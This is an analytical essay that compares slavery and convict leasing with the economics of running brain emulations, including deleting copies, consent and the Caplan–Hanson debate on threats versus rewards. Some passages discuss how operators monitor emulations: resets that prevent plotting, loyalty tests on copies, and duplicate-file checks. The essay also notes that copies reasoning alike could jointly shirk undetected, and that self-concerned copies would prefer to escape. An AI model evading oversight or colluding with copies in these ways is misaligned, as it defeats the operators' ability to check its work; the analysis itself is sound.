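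As slave prices rose, planters spent more on food, housing and medical care, according to an essay by the historian Pieter Emmer for History in Focus. Some population figures are consistent with this. Sheridan (1983) estimates that without imports, Jamaica's slave population would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year in the first quarter of the eighteenth century, and by 3.5, 2.7 and 2.0 per cent a year in the next three. He partly credits better living conditions, though he acknowledges that his calculations are crude. Newcomers died at very high rates during "seasoning", the period of getting used to the work and the climate, so the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment if they made up a smaller share of the population as it grew.

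The figures after 1807 look like stronger support. Higman (1986), in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*, reports that the slave population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. He estimates that Jamaica's fell from 347,000 in 1810 to 319,000 in 1830, a loss of about 0.4 per cent a year, which is a fifth of Sheridan's figure for the end of the previous century.

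Much of this improvement could have happened without kinder owners. After 1807 no new arrivals were going through seasoning. The slave ships had also carried 150 to 180 males for every 100 females, so as the sexes evened out, potential mothers made up a larger share of the population. Higman warns that owners under-recorded both births and deaths, which makes the totals more reliable than any death rate calculated from them. *Medical Statistics*, an 1837 notice of a paper by A. M. Tulloch, gives one such rate, with one West Indian slave in 36 dying each year, compared with one person in 51 in Britain. The notice attributes the higher rate to general causes rather than the conditions of slavery.

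The records of one Jamaican estate suggest the opposite. In *Research Sketch*, Smith describes how he and the economist Martin Forster studied Mesopotamia, a sugar estate with records of 1,099 enslaved people between 1762 and 1832. Its owner, Joseph Foster Barham II, was appalled by the slave trade and stopped buying newly arrived Africans in 1792, fifteen years before the law required it. Women who came to the estate after that had a risk of death about 55 to 75 per cent higher than women who had come before. The estate had begun sending more women into the cane fields, and Smith and Forster estimate that continuous fieldwork shortened a person's survival by about 30 per cent compared with never doing any.

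Under the simple model this should not have happened, because an owner who refuses to buy replacements has a very high replacement cost. But the model holds the value of output fixed, and each extra hour in the fields is worth more when workers are scarce. If scarcity doubled the value of output in the example, the owner would gain 40 a year from harsh treatment instead of 20, and harsh treatment would be profitable at any replacement cost up to 500.

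Copying would instead make workers abundant, which would lower both the cost of replacing them and the price of their work. If that price fell to a tenth, harsh treatment would gain the owner only 2 a year and would be profitable only if replacing a worker cost less than 25. A restart costing 5 is well below that limit, so harsh treatment would still be profitable.

Barbados is another difficulty because its slave population did not decline, even though its planters lost their supply of Africans in the same year as everyone else and about four-fifths of slaves in the old sugar colonies worked on sugar estates. Only 7.1 per cent of its slaves were African-born in 1817, compared with more than 35 per cent in Jamaica. Higman also describes an unusual system of work, in which more than 40 per cent of Barbadian slaves were in the fields by the age of nine, in large squads under female drivers.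 Planters kept up production while taking relatively little working time from the strongest adults. A difference in replacement cost cannot explain that system, which was hard on the children.

Morgan argues that Jamaica's slave population failed to reproduce itself mainly because of poor diet and the harsh routine of sugar work, with disease making matters worse. Owners controlled the diet and the routine, so their incentives could still have mattered. But his explanation also implies that when slaves became more expensive to replace, any incentive to protect them had to counteract the severe harm of sugar work.

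### The American South after the import ban

The United States banned slave imports from 1808. Unlike Caribbean planters, most Southern planters favoured the ban, according to *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010). Anyone who already owned slaves stood to gain if slaves became harder to replace.

Hanson says the South was unusual in raising long-lived slaves from birth. He attributes this partly to low interest rates and a long peace, and partly to the need to preserve the plantations once the ban stopped owners from importing workers. *Demolishing the Myth of the Default Human That Is Killing Black Mothers* likewise describes white physicians taking a growing interest in enslaved women's reproductive lives. When workers are costly to replace, an owner who wants more births has a reason to protect a woman's fertility, but that is much narrower than a reason to protect her welfare.

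The ban probably came too late to explain much of the difference. North America's slave population was already growing by natural increase in the later eighteenth century, faster than the population of any European nation, according to History Cooperative. In the Caribbean and Brazil, deaths commonly exceeded births by enough to shrink the slave population by 20 per cent a decade. By Morgan's figures, about a third of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless at emancipation, compared with 10 per cent in the United States.

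Growth did not speed up after the ban either. *Negro population* (2009), a chapter on American birth and death rates, gives the Black population's growth rate as 38 per cent in the decade from 1800 and 22 per cent in the decade from 1850. Imports of enslaved people account for some of the earlier figure, since they were legal until 1808. According to the chapter, neither the population data nor accounts of living conditions yet explain the long slowdown satisfactorily.

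Interest rates may explain more than the ban does. Harsh treatment often brings in money now and does its damage later, and a high interest rate reduces the present value of the later loss. Suppose the owner in the example has to pay the replacement cost of 500 five years after the harsh treatment. At 5 per cent interest, that payment is worth about 392 today, so gentle treatment is still more profitable. At 30 per cent it is worth about 135, which is below the limit of 250, so harsh treatment is more profitable even though the worker is expensive to replace. Hanson thinks that interest rates in most slave societies were too high for owners to invest in raising children, and that the same short-sightedness often led them to work slaves to death.

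The high interest rates he expects among emulations would also weaken the operator's reason to protect each mind, though speed would offset this effect for some workers. An emulation running at 260 times human speed would live through those five years in a week, so the operator would pay for the damage almost at once and interest would hardly reduce the bill.

Absentee ownership also kept the two regions from the ideal case, in which the same person gains the output and bears the loss. According to Higman, most rural slaves in the British Caribbean belonged to owners who lived elsewhere. Hanson argues that distant owners tended to judge local managers on immediate production. Such a manager gains from a good harvest and may leave before the deaths show up in the accounts. An employer who rents emulations from their owner could have much the same incentives.

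### Prisoners whom nobody owned

After the Civil War, Southern states rented prisoners, most of them Black, to railways, mines and plantations. The Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery except as punishment for crime. A lessee paid for the prisoners' labour but did not own them, so he lost no capital when one died. As Who Built America?'s *Convict Leasing in the South* puts it, he simply rented another. The less he spent on food, clothing and medical care, the more he earned. Of the historical cases, this is the closest to an operator with a stock of copies, because replacing a worker cost almost nothing.

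The writer George Washington Cable collected the states' own prison reports in an essay first printed in 1883 and later included in *The Silent South*. The death rates he found were very high:

| Prisoners | Period | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, inside the prison | 1880–81 | 1.5% |
| Virginia, leased to a railway | 1880–81 | 8–11% |
| North Carolina, leased to railways | 1879–80 | 11.5% |
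| Mississippi, outside gangs | 1880–81 | over 8% |
| Louisiana, all prisoners | 1881 | 14% |
| Texas, railway building | 1879–80 | 4.7% |
| Texas, wood-cutting camps | 1879–80 | over 25% |

The best comparison comes from Virginia, because both groups were prisoners of the same state in the same year. Those on the railway died at least five times as often as those in the prison. The higher of the two railway death rates includes fatal accidents at work.

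In some states, the way officials chose prisoners for leasing probably hid part of the harm. North Carolina leased out only able-bodied men, and Tennessee's warden said he took special care to do the same. Sick men often came back to the main prison, where their deaths would normally count against the prison and not the lessee. Cable included 21 such deaths in his North Carolina figure, for a total of 178 deaths in two years among an average of about 780 men. The official report gave no explanation for these deaths, except that guards had shot 11 men who were trying to escape.

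All these numbers are uncertain. Tennessee's report listed one man as escaping once and being recaptured three times. A prisoner whom doctors expected to die of dropsy appeared among neither the living nor the dead. Arkansas and Louisiana printed no report. When Cable wrote to the Arkansas lessee for information, the man replied that the prison was his private business.

Later and more polemical accounts give higher figures. Facing South's *Crime pays for the private prison industry and modern-day convict leasers* (2011), an opinion piece, reports that nearly a fifth of Mississippi's leased convicts had died by 1882. That fits Cable's 8 per cent a year if it covers about two years. Ida B. Wells, in her 1893 essay *The Convict Lease System*, quotes a newspaper report that 10 per cent of the convicts in one camp died each month. At that rate 72 per cent would die within a year, so it can hardly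 have been typical for long. Brinkley puts Alabama's death rates at about ten times those in states without leasing, and says that a quarter of its Black leased convicts died in 1873.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the 1.6 per cent or so that Cable treats as normal for a well-run American prison. The figures do not show that the absence of an owner was the only cause of the deaths. Building railways through swamps and mountains was dangerous for free men too, and Cable gives no death rate for free workers doing the same jobs. In Texas, prisoners under the same system died about five times as often cutting wood as building railways. Racism helped to keep voters and officials from interfering, and helped to supply replacement prisoners. Courts imposed long sentences for small offences, such as the ten years that 35 men in Georgia were serving for larceny, and Cable feared that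 the demand for cheap labour encouraged such sentences.

Two details in Cable's material show lessees responding to what a loss would cost them. Tennessee's warden remarked that a lessee wanted "punishment that will not cause him to lose the labor of the man". If a flogging put a prisoner in bed for a week, the lessee immediately bore the cost of the lost output. In South Carolina, unlike in almost every other state, lessees also had to pay a penalty for each escape, and by 1881 they owed about $25,000. Cable thought this was partly why the state had fewer escapes than other states that leased prisoners. But a penalty for escapes alone gives guards no reason to keep prisoners healthy, and if the lessee doesn't also have to pay when a prisoner dies, shooting a runaway is cheaper than letting him escape.

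A long contract did not protect prisoners either. Georgia's twenty-year lease gave the lessees little reason to keep each prisoner alive, because it secured them a supply of prisoners that the courts kept replenishing. Cable concluded from the prison rolls that nobody could expect to survive there for more than ten years. The owner of an emulation's snapshot would be in a similar position, since its business might last for decades while each copy lasted a few months.

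Mancini argues that convict leasing ended mainly because of rising lease prices and years of economic decline, and that moral opposition played only a minor part. Brinkley, following him, says that reformers had exposed the abuses in every state within two years of the system's start there, with little effect, and that leasing stopped being profitable once renting a prisoner cost as much as hiring a free worker. But the increase was in the rent, not in the cost of replacing a prisoner. A lessee paid the higher rent however he treated the prisoner, so it gave him a reason to give up leasing but no reason to treat anyone better. According to Brinkley, the states then put the prisoners to work for themselves in chain gangs, where their lives remained short and brutal. Similarly, a tax on every hour that an emulation runs might reduce the number of emulations without improving the treatment of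 any of them. A charge for each ruined copy would raise the replacement cost directly.

### Experience that the snapshot lacks

A prisoner assigned to digging could be replaced the morning after he died. An emulation doing skilled work is harder to replace because it has learned things since its last snapshot, such as the details of a case, a client's temper or a better way to organise the files. The operator loses this knowledge when it restores the snapshot. Hanson reports that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills, and experience would likewise make an emulation more costly to lose.

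The operator can reduce this loss by saving more often. If a year's experience costs 100 to replace and the operator saves once a year, a breakdown costs 50 on average. With monthly saves, it costs about 4. Each new save can overwrite an older one, so frequent saving doesn't have to use much more storage.

Frequent saves are less useful when damage builds up unnoticed. Suppose an emulation starts to go wrong three years before anyone can see it. Every snapshot from those three years contains the damage, so the operator has to go back to an earlier one and loses experience worth 300. The restart costs another 5, which brings the replacement cost to 305, and gentle treatment comes out ahead, 93.9 to 89.5. An operator that cannot detect early signs of a breakdown therefore has more reason to avoid causing one.

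An operator with many copies in the same trade can replace one that breaks down. If it runs a thousand emulated lawyers, for example, it can copy a healthy one with three years of similar experience. It then loses only what was particular to the broken copy, such as its clients' trust and its half-finished cases. An emulation's experience therefore gives the operator the most reason to protect it when it does unusual work alone and keeps the same clients for years. That reason is weakest in large workforces of near-identical copies, where most emulations would be, and it disappears when the operator plans to end the copy after the job anyway.

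### If harshness gains nothing

The example also assumes that harsh treatment raises output from 100 to 120. If it left output at 100 or lowered it, gentle treatment would be more profitable at any replacement cost above zero, however small.

When a mind is cheap to replace, a much smaller gain in output is enough to make harsh treatment worthwhile. With a replacement cost of 500, the extra risk of ruin costs 40 a year, so harsh treatment must raise output by more than 40 per cent to be worthwhile. With a replacement cost of 5, any gain above 0.4 per cent is enough. The reader who commented on Hanson's post reached a similar view by different reasoning. He expects the choice between free and unfree emulations to depend almost entirely on which produces more, and he doubts that monitoring and punishment would repay their cost.

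Neglect can save money directly, even when it does not raise output. Suppose an emulation costs 60 cents an hour to run and has four hours of leisure a day. Switching it off for those hours would save $876 a year. If the lack of leisure left its output unchanged but raised its yearly risk of breaking down by 8 percentage points, the expected loss would be $40,000 a year for a worker who costs $500,000 to replace. For a copy that costs $5,000 to replace, the expected loss would be only $400, so the operator would save a net $476 a year.

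## Short-lived copies that are ended when a task is done

Cutting an emulation's leisure saves the cost of running it for a few hours a day. An operator can save much more by ending the emulation when it gets tired and starting a rested copy in its place. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes this as something an ordinary business might do every evening. The manager need not dislike the workers or treat them unkindly during the day, because the saving comes entirely from hours when they would have been asleep or off duty.

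In Bostrom's account, the operator would do roughly this:

1. Train an emulation for the job, then give it a holiday and a good night's sleep.
2. Let it hear a rousing speech and some stirring music, and save a snapshot while it is eager to start.
3. Start a copy from the snapshot and put it to work.
4. Erase the copy when it tires.
5. Start another copy from the same snapshot. It remembers the holiday and the speech, but nothing of its predecessor's day at work.

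Bostrom thought many digital workers might live for only one day of their own time. He said operators might also end them this soon to reclaim the hardware when demand falls or a better-trained version comes out. In sensitive posts, frequent resets would leave no copy enough time to plot against its operator.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes similar short-lived workers, which he calls "spurs". In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he reports that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, while rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute. An hour of work therefore needs about six minutes of rest. Hanson expects many jobs to be split into tasks of about an hour, and many spurs to last about that long.

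### What a night's rest costs

The emulation from the earlier examples costs 60 cents an hour to run. If it works eight hours a day and spends the other sixteen asleep or at leisure, it costs $14.40 a day, or $1.80 per hour of work. A copy that runs only for the eight working hours costs a third as much, at $4.80 a day, or 60 cents per hour of work.

Most of the saving comes from avoiding the copies' nightly rest, and replacing them every hour adds little more. Hourly replacement saves the six-minute breaks, which would otherwise raise the cost of an hour's work by 10 per cent, but this gain disappears if the hardware stands idle for more than six minutes while the next copy loads.

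An operator could also let the emulation rest at high speed. Slate Star Codex suggests running a worker a thousand times faster during its holiday, so that it is hardly away from its desk. Sixteen hours of rest would then take about a minute. The processing still costs as much as before if its price rises in proportion to speed, but the emulation occupies working memory for far less time. With the two divisions of the 60 cents used earlier, the results are:

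| Arrangement | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Rest at normal speed | $1.80 |
| Fast rest, if processing costs 50 cents and memory 10 | $1.60 |
| Fast rest, if processing costs 25 cents and memory 35 | $1.10 |
| Copy ended after eight hours | $0.60 |

Running emulated workers faster while they rest would make them available around the clock without ending any of them. This still costs more than ending a copy after its task, but the difference is much smaller when memory is the main expense.

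With many copies, one emulation's rest can serve them all. In another of the review's examples, a "trunk" emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning the operator makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. About 99.9 per cent of the emulations running at any moment are then at work, yet every one of them remembers a life of almost constant holiday. Rest has become a fixed cost, like scanning and training. If the snapshot needs *R* hours of rest and the operator runs *N* copies for *h* hours each, every hour of work takes

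1 + *R*/(*N* × *h*)

hours of running time. With 16 hours of rest and one copy working for eight, that is three. With a thousand such copies it is 1.002.

### Work that needs no memory of yesterday

When the operator erases a copy in the evening, what it learned that day is lost. Bostrom points out that nobody could write a book this way, because the author would start each morning with no memory of the day before. But a trained shop assistant or customer service agent may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. The review of Hanson's book gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day with nothing to carry over to the next. When the surgeon tires, the operator lets it finish the current operation, deletes it and restarts the rested version.

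Letting the emulation rest at normal speed costs $9.60 more a day than ending it, which would pay for sixteen more hours of a copy's work. As a rough rule, then, the operator keeps an emulation overnight only if what it learned in eight hours is worth more than sixteen hours of another copy's work. That might well be true of a lawyer in the middle of a long trial, but probably not of someone answering questions about lost parcels.

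Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described a way to use short-lived copies for longer jobs too. The operator takes a new snapshot after the emulation has learned what the job requires, then gives copies of that snapshot short pieces of the work. Suppose an emulated lawyer spends ten hours reading the papers for a merger. Two hundred copies could then check one contract each for an hour, write down what they find and stop. The job takes 210 hours of running time, and each copy starts knowing the papers. Shulman thought such methods might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

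Written notes would preserve the two hundred findings but little of the skill each copy gained while working. Hanson made a related objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. There may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, so a firm relying on brief copies of a single emulation could lose a good deal of innovation. The emulation that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

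Some emulations therefore have to keep learning. Bostrom imagines some spending years on a special training track, with sleep, coaches and regular assessment, even in trades where the daily work needs no long memory. Snapshots of the best would be used to make millions of copies. Nearly all the hours lived in such a trade would then be lived by workers who exist for a single day. Those hours might be fairly pleasant, since the workers would be rested and keen, so much of the moral question is about ending them.

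Some copies would end without anyone having set a time, like the one Hanson imagined being evicted after a failed venture. Such ventures could still be profitable for their backers. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000 and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $200,000. Ten attempts would cost $100,000 and bring in $200,000 on average, even though about nine of the ten copies would be evicted. Hanson applied the same reasoning to war, writing that emulated soldiers with recent backups need not fear death and that their commanders stand to lose only bodies and hardware.

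### Many trials from one snapshot

An operator who can restart the same mind as often as they like can also experiment on it. Shulman described subjecting thousands or millions of copies to different teaching methods, testing the results, building the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest. The operator could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill and only a few to improve them. He therefore thought searching for improvements would be feasible only if experimenters could delete the failed copies and reuse the hardware.

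Starting every copy from the same snapshot makes these experiments much more precise. People differ in talent and mood, so it is hard to tell whether a result came from the training method or the choice of trainees. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a 1 per cent difference in output between two methods takes about 16 × *σ*² subjects per method, where *σ* is the standard deviation of output between subjects, in per cent. The experiment would need 3,600 people per method if their output varied by 15 per cent, but only 36 copies per method if theirs varied by 1.5 per cent.

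That would reduce the number of minds used in each experiment, but the number of experiments could grow by far more. In a workforce of a million copies, a training method that raises output by 1 per cent is worth as much as 10,000 extra workers. The operator could experiment on 10,000 copies for eight hours a day for a year and recover the cost in the year after finding the method. Those copies would live through about 29 million hours of experiments, or more than 3,000 years. If the treatments hurt, the operator would be repeating that pain across many copies and trials to raise output by 1 per cent.

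Stopping each trial at the first sign of distress would prevent much of this, but an experimenter who wants to know whether the distress passes or output recovers has a reason to continue.

Few people would find out if short-lived copies were mistreated in trials, because the deleted copies cannot complain and the emulation that supplied the snapshot remembers none of the trials. Hanson noted that somebody could torture an emulated mind without leaving any direct physical evidence. He suspected that employers would not need harsh experiments to change emulations' values, because ordinary people already vary enough to supply what employers want. This is less reassuring about training, where the operator wants a better worker than anyone has yet found.

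Shulman also describes loyalty tests, in which an operator could put copies through staged situations while observing their emulation software, and so learn how every other copy of that snapshot is likely to behave. The results hold only while the copies stay similar, so ending each copy after a short time also keeps the workforce as loyal as it was when tested.

### What the ended copy loses

The newsletter Exolymph (2016) argues that if there were ten conscious copies of its writer, killing five would be wrong, because each is a separate intelligent mind even if it is identical to the others. On this view, ending a thousand copies every evening causes a thousand deaths each time.

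A defender of short-lived copies might reply that the copy never had a longer life to lose, because the operator would not have started it without planning to end it. This is a reason to think a pleasant day may be better for the copy than never existing, but it does not show that the operator may end the copy once it exists. Similarly, parents who had a child only because they expected to give it up at age ten would still have no right to kill it then.

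Hanson compares ending a short-lived copy to forgetting a drunken party. On this view the loss is much smaller, because a near-identical mind goes on. The comparison has some support in philosophy. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, with the right kind of cause, rather than personal identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong links.

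The usual test of whether a person survives through a copy is Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Because philosophers are divided, their views are a weak basis for ending copies by the million.

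Shulman also notes a limit to the survey question. The traveller who steps out of the machine is a later stage of the one who stepped in, whereas two copies of one snapshot are more like siblings. If a copy stops at five o'clock, no successor remembers its afternoon, and the next morning's copy is linked to it only through their shared snapshot. Someone who thinks that people survive teletransportation can therefore still think that the copy dies when it is stopped.

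Forgetting a party after drinking is closer to the copy's situation than teletransportation is, because it involves the same loss of recent memory. But the drinker wakes up the next day, whereas the copy experiences nothing further. With a thousand copies, the trunk emulation continues whether or not any particular copy ever existed.

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online essay, uses a thought experiment to test how much an extra copy is worth. An organisation running a hundred identical copies of a person can keep one for certain and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping them all and otherwise keeping none. The expected number of survivors is one either way. The author prefers to keep one for certain and calls the reason "identical copy immortality". If that intuition is right, ending a copy matters much less while another identical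 one is running.

The preference could have another explanation, however, since many people would also rather save one of a hundred strangers for certain than gamble on saving all or none. The example is evidence about copies only if the preference is stronger for them than for strangers. In any case, working copies stop being identical as soon as they start different tasks.

That suggests measuring the loss by how far the copy has diverged from the minds that remain. Ending a copy after ten minutes would then be trivial, and ending one after ten years would be close to killing a person. Slate Star Codex retells a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings. When they retire, one copy chosen at random keeps the money and the rest disappear. By then the copies have lived whole careers apart, so the survivor hardly replaces the others.

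These views also have opposite implications for how often an operator should reset. The table compares two ways of filling a post for eight hours. The last row uses the assumption, for illustration only, that the loss grows with the square of the hours lived. The units differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| How one counts the loss | Eight copies, one hour each | One copy, eight hours |
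|---|---|---|
| Every ending is a death | 8 | 1 |
| Hours forgotten | 8 | 8 |
| Loss grows with the square of the hours | 8 | 64 |

Hanson's hourly copies are eight times as bad as daily ones if every ending is a death, but one-eighth as bad if the loss accelerates as a copy diverges from its original. Hourly copies save the operator little compared with daily ones, so someone worried about deaths could give them up at small cost, while giving up daily endings would cost far more.

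### Consent before the copy starts

Hanson's answer doesn't require settling what the copy loses. In Overcoming Bias, he points out that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. An emulation would accept that its copy starts with certain resources and that the copy's life ends when the copy can no longer pay for it. In 1994, he imagined an emulation agreeing to be copied if it judged that the copy would find its life worth living.

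If the operator takes the snapshot after the emulation agrees, every copy remembers agreeing, whereas a child has no memory of making a parent's decision about them. The emulation also knows that two minds will wake with its memories, one that will go home and one that will work until it is ended. If it cares equally about both, it has a reason to refuse bad terms.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that the people most willing to have short-lived copies made of them might be egoists who do not identify with their copies. They would agree to almost any terms because they expect someone else to bear the consequences. An operator looking for quick consent would get it most easily from these people, even though their consent is the weakest evidence of what the copy would want.

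An earlier agreement to end a copy is not enough to override the copy's refusal if it changes its mind. If the copy is the same person who signed, it did consent, but people can usually withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies. A patient may refuse an operation on the morning of the surgery. If the copy is a different person, the signer had no authority to agree to its death.

A defender of binding consent can reply that a promise would be useless if people could always drop it when it became unpleasant. The operator started the copy and paid for its hardware because of the agreement. This is a good argument for making the copy, or the emulation that signed for it, pay compensation. It is a much weaker argument for ending a mind that is asking to go on, because an erased copy cannot recover from the bargain as a person who sells a house usually can.

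An operator could let copies change their minds about being ended, archive those that object, and still save money. Archiving a copy would take the $1,500 storage fund worked out earlier. The operator saves $9.60 for each copy it ends in the evening, so it would still save money overall if fewer than about one copy in 156 objected. Storing only what has changed since the snapshot might cost far less. If the changes took up 1 per cent of the space, the fund would be $15, and nearly two-thirds of the copies could object before the saving disappeared. Nobody knows how much of a brain model changes in a day. Archiving also only postpones the question of whether to end the copy, unless somebody eventually restarts it.

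Copies of one mind in similar jobs will tend to react alike, so the operator runs the risk that almost all of them will refuse to be ended, though it might also find that almost none do. This similarity also means that a few copies' answers could help predict the others'. Before using a snapshot widely, the operator could run a few copies through a full day, ask each in the last hour whether it still agrees to be ended, and let any that refuse go on living. If none refused, that would be better evidence of consent than an agreement signed that morning. It would still be weak evidence if the operator had chosen the mind for its compliance, or if the copies thought that refusing would lead to something worse for them.

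### Copies that accept it for the group

Consent matters less to an operator whose workers are willing to be ended after each day's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such groups would have large advantages because they could start and delete members freely, while emulations concerned for themselves "would prefer to escape".

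We can't infer from a member's willingness to be deleted whether it thinks it will survive, because members could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might believe that they survive in the other copies. Others might think that they die and accept it anyway, like a soldier who would give her life for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her commitments.

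Shulman argues that even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to encourage loyalty among its copies. If A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A best gets what it wants when B and C care equally about each other. A would therefore want to train them to do so before they part.

Shulman expected such groups to do well in an unregulated market, since they could outbid more self-concerned emulations for hardware. He was more worried that a government could staff its police and army with copies of one loyal snapshot and replace each copy before its views had time to change. He also worried that a group might accept a war that destroyed 90 per cent of its members if it could replace them afterwards. Shulman thought the same methods could help rival states enforce treaties, by letting them send joint teams of inspectors whose memories both sides regularly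 reset.

Hanson doubts that ending copies requires this much loyalty. In Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains cheaply. He notes that farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, yet they did not need to share their neighbours' values. He also thinks that evolution and culture have already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so pushing them further might reduce something else, such as mental agility. He observes that teams and firms tend to share values more closely than nations do. He concludes that emulation might lead to loyal groups somewhat larger than today's, but far short of a single group running the world.

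He is probably right about scale, but contracts are weaker when a copy is about to end. People usually keep contracts because they want future wages or a good reputation, and a copy that will soon end whatever it does has neither to protect. In his 1994 article, Hanson suggested lending money to a family of copies as a whole, or refusing loans to every member if one defaulted on purpose. Such penalties can restrain a copy in its last hour only if it cares what happens to the others, so the contract still depends on a little of the loyalty that Shulman described. An operator whose copies care only about themselves would have to watch them most closely just before they end.

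## Whether threats or rewards get more work from an emulation

Watching a copy benefits an operator only if the operator can act on what it sees. It could threaten a lazy copy with pain, or promise a diligent one money, leisure or a longer life. In the summer of 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued in a series of blog posts over whether threats or rewards would produce more work. Caplan expected operators to rule most emulations by fear. Hanson expected them to treat most emulations much as firms treat skilled staff today, because he thought harsher methods would get less work out of them.

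### The exchange in 2016

The argument started from a passage in *The Age of Em* where Hanson noted that employers in advanced economies hardly ever use pain to motivate people. He took this as a sign that pain does not work well in modern jobs. In a review that June, Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit if hurt. Under Stalin and Hitler, when quitting meant death, bosses used pain freely. Even the physicists who built Stalin's atomic bomb feared execution if they took too long, and Caplan thought this fear drove them powerfully. He added that the best way to make such threats believable is to carry them out without mercy.

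In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity. He read the research on motivation as showing that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour. He thought emulations were best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work out of those people by threatening to hurt them.

Caplan replied that this research was about people who could quit. The camps had been unproductive, he said, because their main purpose was to crush enemies. He argued that slave owners in the past had mixed rewards with punishments because they didn't know exactly what each worker could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill 90 per cent of his slaves. Owners of emulations would know much more, since most of their workers would be copies of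 a few exceptional people.

Hanson asked for evidence. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that he had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none claimed that tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. Caplan referred him to the economics of slavery, so Hanson read some of it and published a summary. Caplan then restated his case in July. Caplan argued in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would their legal systems.
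2. People would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. Apart from those barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability, especially if the owner can pick docile people to copy.
4. Copying removes that reason. An employer makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives and sees what they achieve. It then orders all the other copies to do as well or suffer horrible pain.
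5. Owners would have little reason to relax their control later, because kindness would cost more as the emulation economy grew, and docile workers would not organise a rebellion.

The fourth step matters most for choosing between threats and rewards. If an employer knows exactly what a worker can do, it can demand that much and punish only those who hold back.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson identified productivity as the core of the disagreement, and he addressed it in his next post. *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the boss of a galley. If the boss can see each rower, he can whip or fine the lazy ones. If he can see only how fast the ship is moving, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrives, wind and luck affect the result so much that a rower has little reason to try.

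Hanson then considers workers who know things the boss does not, such as a captain who chooses a route by the weather and the risk of pirates. These workers collect an information rent, which is extra pay or slack they get because the boss cannot see what they know or do. He agrees with Caplan that copying would reveal a worker's permanent abilities, but argues that most information rents in complex modern jobs come from the details of the work at a particular moment, which tests on other copies would not reveal. He also warns that resentful workers look for hidden ways to do damage, that unhappy ones lower the mood of colleagues and customers, and that fear makes it harder to think.

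Later that month, Caplan accepted part of the history behind this. He thought artisan and city slaves were treated better than field slaves because owners had imperfect information about their productivity. The two men therefore largely agree about why those slaves were better off, but disagree about how far copying an emulation would reduce its owner's ignorance.

### What a test on other copies can show

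Suppose an owner has workers whose best daily output ranges from 60 pages to 140, and cannot tell how much each one can do. If the owner sets a quota of 100, some workers will be punished even though they are doing all they can, while a quota of 60 lets the strongest do less than half of what they could. With copies of one mind, the owner can run Caplan's test, find that this mind can manage 100 pages, and demand 100 from every copy. As Caplan says, this eliminates the rent that strong workers used to collect.

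Now suppose the files differ in difficulty. An emulated lawyer working at full effort gets through 80 pages a day of a hard file, 100 of an ordinary one and 120 of an easy one. Each kind is equally common, and only the copy handling a file knows which kind it is. If the operator demands 100 pages, it punishes the copy on every hard day, however hard the copy works. If it demands 80, it never punishes full effort, but the copy can leave a fifth of its capacity unused on average. Testing more copies beforehand doesn't help, because the operator still doesn't know how hard today's file is.

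The operator could get around this by giving the same file to a second copy and comparing the results. Doing so for one file in twenty would add only 5 per cent to running costs, and a copy that idled while the other worked would be easy to spot. But two copies of the same snapshot are likely to reason alike. If one realises that both can safely do less work, the other probably will too, and the comparison will show nothing wrong. A copy of a different mind would be a more independent check, though it would add some uncertainty about how much that mind can do.

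Reading effort directly from the emulation's software would be a better solution. Shulman imagined something similar for testing loyalty. But Hanson expects engineers to copy brains long before they understand how the whole brain is organised, so reading effort this way may not be possible.

### When inspections are unreliable

The rowers' problem can be put into numbers. Suppose hard work costs the worker 10, in whatever units it uses to weigh effort against pain. It passes inspection with probability *p* if it works hard and *q* if it does not, and suffers a penalty *F* if it fails. Working hard is worthwhile for it only if

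*F* × (*p* − *q*) ≥ 10.

The smallest penalty that works is therefore 10 divided by the difference that effort makes to the chance of passing.

| | Reliable inspection | Noisy inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing without effort | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of passing with effort | 95% | 55% |
| Smallest penalty that works | 22 | 200 |
| Diligent workers punished | 5% | 45% |
| Average punishment per diligent worker | 1.1 | 90 |
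| Average bonus, if the operator rewards passing instead | 21 | 110 |

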